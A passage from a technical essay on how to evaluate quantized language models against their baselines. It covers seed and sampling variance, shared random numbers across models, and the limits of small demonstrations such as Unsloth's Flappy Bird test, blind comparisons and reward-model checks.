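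Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and they recommend finding the best temperature for each model. Whether to do this for a compressed model depends on the purpose of the test. If the model will replace its baseline in an existing product, both should use the product's settings. If the tester tunes the compressed model's temperature, the baseline's should be tuned the same way, with questions outside the test used for both.

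*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects to deterministic output more generally, because one answer per question doesn't show how likely the model was to give a different one. If compression lowers the probability of a correct one-token answer from 90% to 55%, greedy decoding still gets the question right, but ten random samples would give about nine correct answers before compression and five or six after.

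This is a good argument against relying on one greedy answer, but a weaker one against repeatable arithmetic. With repeatable kernels and a recorded seed, which fixes the random numbers, a tester can draw many different answers and still reproduce each one. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish identical output from "distributional reproducibility", in which different answers keep appearing with about the same frequency, and the second is closer to what a compression test needs.

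### What extra runs can reduce

If a model samples its answers, each question has some probability of being answered correctly, π. The error in the average score has two sources. The test might have contained easier or harder questions, and the model might have been lucky or unlucky on the questions it got. Wang separates the two:

total variance = question variance + sampling variance

The question variance is the variance of π between questions. The sampling variance is the average of π(1 − π). With N questions and K runs of each, the standard error of the score is

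SE = √((question variance + sampling variance / K) / N)

Extra runs reduce only the sampling part. More questions reduce both.

The same formula works for the difference between two models. The question variance is then the variance of the change in π, and the sampling variance is the sum of the two models' sampling variances.

On a hypothetical test of 30 questions, the baseline always gets ten right, always gets ten wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other ten. Compression lowers that 50% to 40% and changes nothing else, so the true loss in accuracy is 3.3 percentage points. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points.

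| Runs per question | Baseline's score | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 7.5 | 0.9 |

Extra runs greatly improve the comparison between the two models, because the same questions are hard for both, but they barely improve the estimate of the baseline's general ability, because most of that error comes from having only 30 questions. With 120 answers per model, using 120 different questions would give an error of 3.7 points for the difference, about the same as four runs of 30, but would reduce the error in the baseline's score from 7.9 points to 4.6. Liu and colleagues combined four years of AIME problems to get more questions.

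Wang found a similar pattern on real benchmarks, where the sampling part is usually larger than the question part in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for the difference to count as significant with one run each, and by 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs.

Lowering the temperature can leave the total error nearly unchanged, so it doesn't replace averaging over repeated runs. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total error was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. The lower temperature reduced the error from sampling but increased the error from the choice of questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

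Many researchers run a test several times and use the standard deviation of the total scores as the error bar. This leaves out the variance due to the choice of questions, and it estimates the variance due to sampling the model's answers less precisely than the same runs allow. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, Wang estimated the sampling variance from the scores on each question instead of the five totals, and the variance of that estimate was about 500 times smaller.

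### How much scores vary between seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each, at a temperature of 0.8. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds, because a score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later results, the standard deviations for these nine models are between 3.2 and 7.7 points on AIME 2024, with ten seeds, and between 0.2 and 1.4 points on the 500 questions of MATH-500, with three seeds.

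With sampling, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across seeds. Yuan and colleagues got 9.15 points across set-ups for the same model with greedy decoding in BF16. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that greedy decoding didn't make the model's score any steadier. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the same model scored from 41.7% to 65.0% on AIME 2024 across 16 seeds.

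Most compression tests on AIME need more than the ten seeds that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend as a minimum for small benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of 2.7 points from sampling alone, so only a gap of more than about 5 points would be distinguishable from sampling noise. With 64 runs, the smallest distinguishable gap is about 2 points. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that two averages of five runs could differ by as much as 5 to 10 points on AIME, and they used 50 to 64 runs for AIME 2025.

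*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) shows how misleading a single comparison can be. A 4-bit GPTQ model scored 58.1% on GPQA and its BF16 baseline scored 50.0%, a gap of 16 questions. With a penalty that shortened the answers, the baseline scored 56.6% and the 4-bit model 51.5%. The penalty may have affected the two models differently, but with so few questions, chance could explain much of the reversal.

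Large effects take fewer runs to detect. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) compared two ways of compressing the KV cache on AIME 2025, using three seeds. The better method led by at least 6.7 points with every seed and every model, and the standard deviation between seeds never exceeded 2.8 points.

Averaging also seems to remove most rounding noise. Yuan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME in BF16 under six set-ups. The standard deviation of its average score across the set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 sampled answers per question and 0.4 with 64. They describe rounding as an extra source of variation that calls for more runs, but a standard deviation of 6.3 points per run would by itself produce about 1.6 points after averaging 16 runs and 0.8 after 64. So changing the set-up seems to have had much the same effect as changing the seed.

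Hardware could still shift the average. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and the AIME 2024 averages differed by up to 6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 8 points for a smaller model. However, chance could explain much of the 6-point difference. If each average came from ten seeds, the best and worst of five would differ by about 4.6 points by chance alone.

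### Giving both models the same random numbers

Sampling error also shrinks if both models use the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) starts with two identical models. These always write the same text if they share random numbers, but if they don't, their answers often differ and it can take many samples to show that they are equally good.

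Suppose the baseline and the compressed model each have to choose between two tokens, A and B. The baseline gives A a probability of 0.52 and the compressed model gives it 0.48. The program draws one random number between 0 and 1 for both models, and each model writes A if the number is below its probability for A. Both write A if the number is below 0.48, and both write B if it is above 0.52. They differ only when the number falls between 0.48 and 0.52, which happens 4% of the time.

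| Method | How often the two models differ |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% |
| Separate random numbers | 50% (0.52 × 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.48) |
| Shared random numbers | 4% (0.52 − 0.48) |

If A is correct, the true loss is 4 points. Greedy decoding turns it into a complete failure on this question. Both kinds of sampling give the right loss on average, but shared numbers need far fewer samples. For a single question, the variances are related by

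Var(separate) = Var(shared) + 2 × Cov(shared)

where each variance refers to the difference between the two marks, and the covariance is the one under shared random numbers. Here the covariance is 0.48 − 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.2304. The variance falls from 0.4992 to 0.0384, so the tester needs about a thirteenth as many samples for the same precision.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues state this formula for a whole benchmark, but it is exact only for a single question. Across a benchmark, the models' marks are also correlated because some questions are easier for both, and a paired comparison already benefits from that. Sharing random numbers reduces only the sampling part of the error, so the benchmark still needs enough questions.

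With more than two tokens, the program can use the Gumbel-max method. It draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, adds it to the log of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Both models use the same set of random numbers. Suppose the baseline gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, compression swaps the probabilities of A and B, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2. The baseline's totals are −0.39, −0.02 and −2.50, and the compressed model's are −0.62, 0.21 and −2.50, so both models write B. With greedy decoding, the baseline would write A and the compressed model would write B.

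The researchers note that the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works this way, so the two models can share random numbers by using the same seed. Each question needs its own seed, because if one seed serves a whole batch and the models process the questions in different orders, the same question may get different random numbers.

### Tests on quantized models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues used ten seeds per question to compare Llama models of different sizes, and one 8-bit and two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU's computer science questions, sharing random numbers let them compare the models with 1 and 3 billion weights using 40% fewer samples for the same error. For models that were similar enough, the reduction reached 75%, equivalent to halving the error with the same number of samples.

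The saving was less reliable in other tests. About 40% of Qwen model pairs needed at least 10% fewer samples on the computer science questions, compared with 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. Sharing randomness made almost no difference when the two models were very different. Most of the answers were also very short, so the study provides little evidence about long reasoning. The models wrote one letter for MMLU, and for GSM8K they were prompted to reply with a single number.

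In another test, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to 500 chat prompts. The 8-bit Llama and its baseline tied for first place when the models used separate random numbers, but the baseline came first alone when they shared them. Among the Mistral models, however, both quantized versions ranked above their baseline with shared numbers. The rankings counted only wins, and sharing tends to produce more ties, so win rates with and without sharing aren't directly comparable.

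### Why sharing weakens as answers get longer

Sharing random numbers helps only while the two models generate nearly the same tokens. Once their tokens differ, each model continues from a different text, and the same random number may select between "multiply" and "divide" for one model and between "so" and "therefore" for the other.

Suppose the original and compressed models have a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step while their texts still match. The chance that the texts are still identical is 37% after 100 tokens (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than 0.01% after 1,000, and a reasoning model may write 10,000 or more. The two models' scores can still be correlated if their texts share a good start, but most of the benefit of shared randomness will usually be gone.

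Shared randomness works best for one-token answers, but a tester can often read the probabilities of those directly instead of sampling. It is therefore most useful for written answers of up to a few dozen tokens. It adds almost no work, so it is worth trying on longer answers too, but the tester shouldn't plan on needing fewer runs for them.

### A protocol for written answers

1. Use the temperature, top-p and token limit that users will have, for both models. If that means sampling, a greedy run is an optional extra.
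2. Record the software, number format, GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Turn on repeatable arithmetic if the software supports it for both models.
3. Run a small pilot to estimate the question and sampling variances, and use them to choose the number of questions and runs. Add questions first if suitable ones are available.
4. Give every combination of question and run its own seed, and use the same seeds for both models.
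5. Rerun the baseline with new seeds, or with a different batch size if decoding is greedy. If the compressed model needs different hardware, run the baseline on that hardware too, if it fits.
6. Average each model's marks on each question, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from these differences. Sixty-four runs of 30 questions still count as 30 questions.
7. Save every answer.

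Rerunning the baseline shows how many flips to expect without compression. In the 30-question example, two runs of the same uncompressed model would differ on five questions on average. Suppose a rerun of a baseline on 500 questions flips 60 marks (31 losses and 29 gains), and one run of the compressed model flips 70 (42 losses and 28 gains). Most of those 70 flips would probably have happened without compression. The evidence of harm is that losses exceed gains by 14, which has a one-sided p-value of about 0.06, so the tester needs more runs or questions before deciding.

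## What small demonstrations can and cannot show

People often judge a compressed model by a single demonstration. Someone asks it for a small game or animation and posts the result. This takes minutes, whereas a careful test takes hundreds of questions and many runs. Anyone can see whether a game works, but it is much harder to tell from one demonstration how much capability the model has lost.

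### The Flappy Bird test

In January 2025, Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, cut DeepSeek-R1 from 720 GB to 131 GB. Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) explains that about 88% of the weights belong to the model's experts. Unsloth stored most of these weights at about 1.58 bits each and kept more sensitive parts at 4 bits or more. It also made larger selective versions, and versions that used the same low precision in every layer.

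Instead of using general benchmarks, Unsloth tested its compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1 with one prompt, which asked for the game Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Each version made three attempts, each with a different seed, at a temperature of 0.6. Unsloth marked each game on ten criteria worth up to one point each, such as random colours, a visible score and whether the program ran. The table summarises the marks reported in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit*.

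| Version | Size | Score for each seed | Average | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 131 GB | 7, 7.25, 6.5 | 6.92 | 0 of 3 |
| Uniform | 133 GB | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Selective | 158 GB | 9.75, 9.5, 8 | 9.08 | 3 of 3 |
| Uniform | 149 GB | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 0 of 3 |
| Selective | 183 GB | 9.5, 8, 10 | 9.17 | 2 of 3 |
| Uniform | 175 GB | 5, 6, 7.5 | 6.17 | 0 of 3 |

Unsloth showed one game from DeepSeek's own chat service beside one from the 131 GB version, but it did not score the original model. We therefore can't tell from the 131 GB version's score of 6.92 how much compression lowered performance. If the original would have scored 7, the loss was almost nothing, and if it would have scored 9.5, the loss was more than a quarter. The larger selective versions scored about 9, so the original probably would have too, but that is a guess.

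None of the 131 GB version's programs ran as written. Each had an error in a line that set the score: `score =!inc`, `score =B4` and `score =3D 0`. Unsloth's notes describe how the games played, so someone must have corrected the programs first. According to Unsloth, this version gets about one token in 8,000 wrong. Even at that rate, if the errors were random, 22% of 2,000-token programs and 63% of 8,000-token programs would contain at least one.

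The marking rule matters here as much as it did in Hu's tests of tool use. If programs that didn't run got no marks, the 131 GB version would score 0, the same as the uniform version. The 183 GB version would fall from 9.17 to 6.5, well below the smaller 158 GB version.

### What three games can establish

The test was good at exposing gross failure. The 133 GB uniform version endlessly repeated phrases such as "Colours with dark" and never produced a program. Failing this way on an ordinary request is enough to reject a model without running a benchmark.

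The test also gives good evidence that selective compression worked better on this prompt. At each of the three sizes, all three games from the selectively compressed model scored higher than all three from the uniformly compressed one. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20 at a single size, and one time in 8,000 at all three.

Unsloth's other comparison, in which the 131 GB selective version beat the 175 GB uniform one, is weaker. The gap was only 0.75 points, about one standard error, and the uniform version produced the best of those six games.

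Even when a compressed model fails badly, compression may not be the cause. When Unsloth tested other people's versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, some failed because of a bug in the chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model. Correcting the template fixed the error without changing the weights. Anyone who sees a compressed model produce nonsense should run the original in the same software before blaming compression.

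### How little a few successes rule out

Suppose a model fails at a task with probability *p*. It succeeds in *n* independent tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce *n* successes in a row at least 5% of the time is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The table also gives the chance that a demonstration would miss a fault that affects 1% of outputs.

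| Successes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as | Chance of missing a 1% fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 63% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

The 158 GB version produced three working games in three tries, which is compatible with a failure rate above 50%. If a model succeeds in all n tries and n is more than about 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n.

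These limits apply only to the kind of try that the tester repeated. Running a Flappy Bird prompt with new seeds shows how reliably a model can write that game, but the model could succeed every time and still fail at most other programs. For a claim about programming in general, three seeds on one prompt count as one try. One successful try leaves a failure rate of up to 95% possible, and even that limit assumes that the tester picked the prompt at random.

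The 131 GB version's three errors all came straight after "score =", so they may be one fault that appeared three times. Testing with more seeds might keep reproducing it, while a prompt for a program without a score might never trigger it.

### Chosen examples and lenient marking

People rarely pick a demonstration at random. If a model fails on half of all prompts, someone who tries five has a 97% chance of getting at least one success to post. A viewer who sees only that success can't tell this model from one that always succeeds. Unsloth avoided part of this problem by publishing its full prompt and all 18 outputs, but it still chose the prompt.

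The choice of Flappy Bird may have favoured the compressed models. In *any benchmark results?*, a thread in which Wei-Wu asked Unsloth for ordinary benchmarks, one reply objected that the test mainly measures memory because the web is full of copies of this game. The concern is reasonable, because in code that appeared often in its training data, a model is likely to give one next token a much higher probability than the rest, and rounding rarely changes which token ranks first when the gap is wide. The objection goes a little too far, though, because the prompt also asked for unusual features such as randomly chosen bird shapes.

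Marking can also favour one side. Unsloth made the selective versions and marked the games itself, and it does not describe hiding which version wrote each game. Many of the marks were half or quarter points, which leave room for judgement. An extra half point on each of four criteria would add 2 points to a game's score, which is more than the gap between some of the versions but too little to explain the gap between 6.92 and 0.

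A result may also get a high total score without being useful. One game from the 183 GB version scored 9.5 out of 10, although Unsloth itself described the game as too hard to play.

Fluent wrong answers are harder to spot than broken games. Dutta and colleagues give an example from Llama-2-70B. The prompt was a question about what happens to the radius and period of a satellite's circular orbit if its speed decreases. The baseline correctly answered that both increase. The 8-bit version answered that the radius shrinks and the period grows, and the 4-bit version answered that the radius shrinks and the period stays the same. Both answers are impossible, because a smaller orbit always has a shorter period. Both versions gave confident explanations based on physics, so a reader who didn't know the subject could easily accept them.

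### Reading answers systematically

Dutta and colleagues took their example from a larger reading of Llama-2-70B's replies to MT-Bench. They compared the baseline with 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with bitsandbytes, found problems on about 30 questions and published ten of them. In those ten, the 8-bit version's replies were usually better than the 4-bit version's but worse than the baseline's.

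These examples can show what kinds of errors compression causes, but not how often. The researchers selected questions where they had seen problems, and gave no matching count of questions where a compressed version did better. They also read answers from the model whose MT-Bench scores had fallen the most of the five they tested. They describe their reading as subjective and possibly unrepresentative.

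GPT-4 marked every reply, so its scores are less selective. The 4-bit versions scored lower than their baselines in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the versions with 8-bit weights scored lower in seven of 13. The losses were larger in the second turn of the conversations, where they reached 10% for Llama-2-70B.

Fourteen out of 15 is not conclusive, because the comparisons share only five baselines. When the scores for each model's 4-bit versions are averaged, four of the five models got worse, which would happen by chance about one time in five. The scores and the errors the researchers found by reading together suggest real damage at 4 bits, but the scores don't measure it precisely.

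### Blind comparisons

A tester can turn this kind of reading into much stronger evidence by deciding on the method first:

1. Choose the prompts before seeing any output, from the kinds of request that users will make.
2. Run both models on every prompt with the same settings, and keep every reply.
3. Show the marker each pair of replies in random order, without saying which model wrote which.
4. Ask which reply is better, allow ties, and count the results.

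Ties drop out of the calculation, as unchanged marks do in McNemar's test. Suppose that on 100 prompts the marker prefers the baseline 45 times and the compressed model 25 times, with 30 ties. If neither model were better, the 70 preferences would favour the baseline at least this heavily about 1% of the time. If the marker is another language model, it should be given each pair of answers in both orders, because some models favour an answer for its position.

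Human evaluators sometimes notice damage that automatic scores miss. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) compared a 4-bit version of Command, a model with 103 billion weights, with its 16-bit baseline. Automatic tests showed a loss of 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese. On difficult, realistic prompts, human evaluators reported losses of 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese. Because the prompts and the kinds of marking differed, the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much damage the automatic tests missed, but it does suggest that people can notice differences even when automatic losses are small.

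Blind comparison can also ease doubts about a compressed model. Kurtić and colleagues recall that many people doubted the quantized Llama-3.1-405B when it came out. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two replies without knowing which models wrote them, later suggested that it had lost almost nothing.

### From errors to counted tests

Reading is also a good way to find out which tests to write. A program can easily check for several of the mistakes that Dutta and colleagues found.

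| What the 4-bit model did | Test to run on many new prompts |
|---|---|
| Did not begin a story with the required sentence | Compare the first sentence with the one in the prompt |
| Listed a 1954 book when asked for books published after 1980 | Check every year in the list |
| Turned a rating of 8.2 into a B and a rating of 8.0 into a B+ | Check that a higher number never gets a lower letter |
| Capitalised the second word of each sentence instead of starting it with an "A" | Check the first letter of every sentence |

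The prompts must be new, because the tester already knows that the compressed model failed the old ones. With several hundred new prompts, the tester can count losses and gains and calculate an error bar, as with any other benchmark. Shrestha and colleagues' arithmetic and parenthesis probes show why such narrow tests are useful, since each one isolates an error visible in the pruned models' writing.

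### Comparing texts automatically

Reading every reply is impractical, so Kurtić and colleagues used four automatic scores to compare the replies of compressed Llama-3.1 models with those of their baselines. The models answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with greedy decoding. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore and semantic textual similarity (STS) use other neural networks to compare meaning. All four scores have a maximum of 1.

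| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 405 billion weights | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The compressed models changed much of the wording but mostly stayed on the same subject and made similar points. The researchers conclude that the compressed models write high-quality text, but these scores alone can't establish that because they measure how similar two texts are, not whether either is correct. For example, "The radius will increase" and "The radius will decrease" contradict each other but share three of their four words, so their ROUGE-1 score is 0.75, higher than the average for the largest models. Scores that compare meaning can also stay high when a single word reverses a claim.

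The scores would be easier to interpret next to the same scores for two runs of the baseline, whose greedy texts can differ too.

The separate Arena-Hard grading gives more direct evidence about quality. The 8-billion-parameter baseline had a win rate of 25.8%, and its three compressed versions had win rates of 24.0%, 26.8% and 27.2%. The largest model's baseline had a win rate of 67.4%, and its compressed versions ranged from 64.6% to 66.9%. A paired comparison would have detected a small loss more reliably than the separate confidence intervals the researchers report.

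### Finding rare faults in many replies

A small demonstration is unlikely to reveal a fault that ruins one reply in 1,000, and such a fault barely changes a benchmark score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a fault of this kind in Llama 3.1 405B when Meta compressed it to FP8. The model occasionally produced corrupted responses even though its benchmark results were strong.

The cause was a scale factor that was sometimes too large. Hard-to-predict tokens, such as dates, could produce very large activations. The software set a large scale factor to fit them, which rounded many small values to zero. Meta fixed this by capping the scale factor at 1,200. It also left the first and last layers in 16 bits and gave each row of numbers its own scale factor.

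To check for such changes, Meta recommends comparing reward-model scores for 100,000 responses from the FP8 and BF16 versions. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which replies people will prefer. Meta found this check more informative than benchmarks, though it doesn't say the check revealed the corrupted responses. With the fixes in place, the two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution.

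It is important to look at the whole distribution of scores because rare failures barely change the average. If one response in 1,000 is corrupted and scores five standard deviations below average, the average of 100,000 responses falls by only 0.005 standard deviations, about as much as it could change by chance. But 100 responses would be at the very bottom of the scale, where the baseline has almost none.

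The method has two weaknesses. A reward model, like a human reader, may give a high score to a fluent wrong answer. And the two score distributions can match even if some replies got better and others got worse, so the tester should also compare the two scores for each prompt.

### Unsloth's later tests

By September 2025, Unsloth was publishing results on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark in which models write and edit code. David Sluys, an outside volunteer, ran most of the tests, about three times each. This time the results included scores for the original model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

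| Version | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 71.6% |
| 5-bit | | 70.7% |
| 4-bit | | 69.7% |
| 3-bit | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| 2-bit | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| 1-bit | 57.8% | 55.7% |

These results answer the question that the Flappy Bird test left open, though for a different model. The 1-bit version could still write code, but it scored 16 to 18 points below the original. The benchmark has only 225 tasks, so a single run can't reliably detect small losses. If compression changed the outcome on 10% of the tasks, the loss would have to be at least about 6 points to be reliably detected.

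The same limit applies to a test of Qwen3-Coder by Fernanda24, a Hugging Face user, who reported that a 4-bit version matched its baseline. The scores differed by only two tasks, but with the same 10% of marks changed, the true loss could still be more than 4 points.

People still use small demonstrations. In 2026, Unsloth gave the same prompt, asking for an aquarium that cracks and bursts, to a 1-bit version of Kimi K3, the ordinary Kimi K3 and two other companies' models. This improved on the Flappy Bird test by including the ordinary model, but it still used only one prompt, and one commenter asked for a wide range of benchmarks instead.

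In its November 2026 notes, Unsloth also compares compressed models with their baselines on 300 prompts kept out of its calibration data. Both models continue each prompt for 32 tokens with greedy decoding. A 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the baseline on about 77% of single next tokens but scored only about 8% on this longer comparison. Unsloth warns that this version can still answer short factual questions but often loops and fails to use tools, so a demonstration with only short questions would miss its worst faults. The warning doesn't apply to every 1-bit model. A 1-bit version of the larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which requires a model to complete tasks on the command line.
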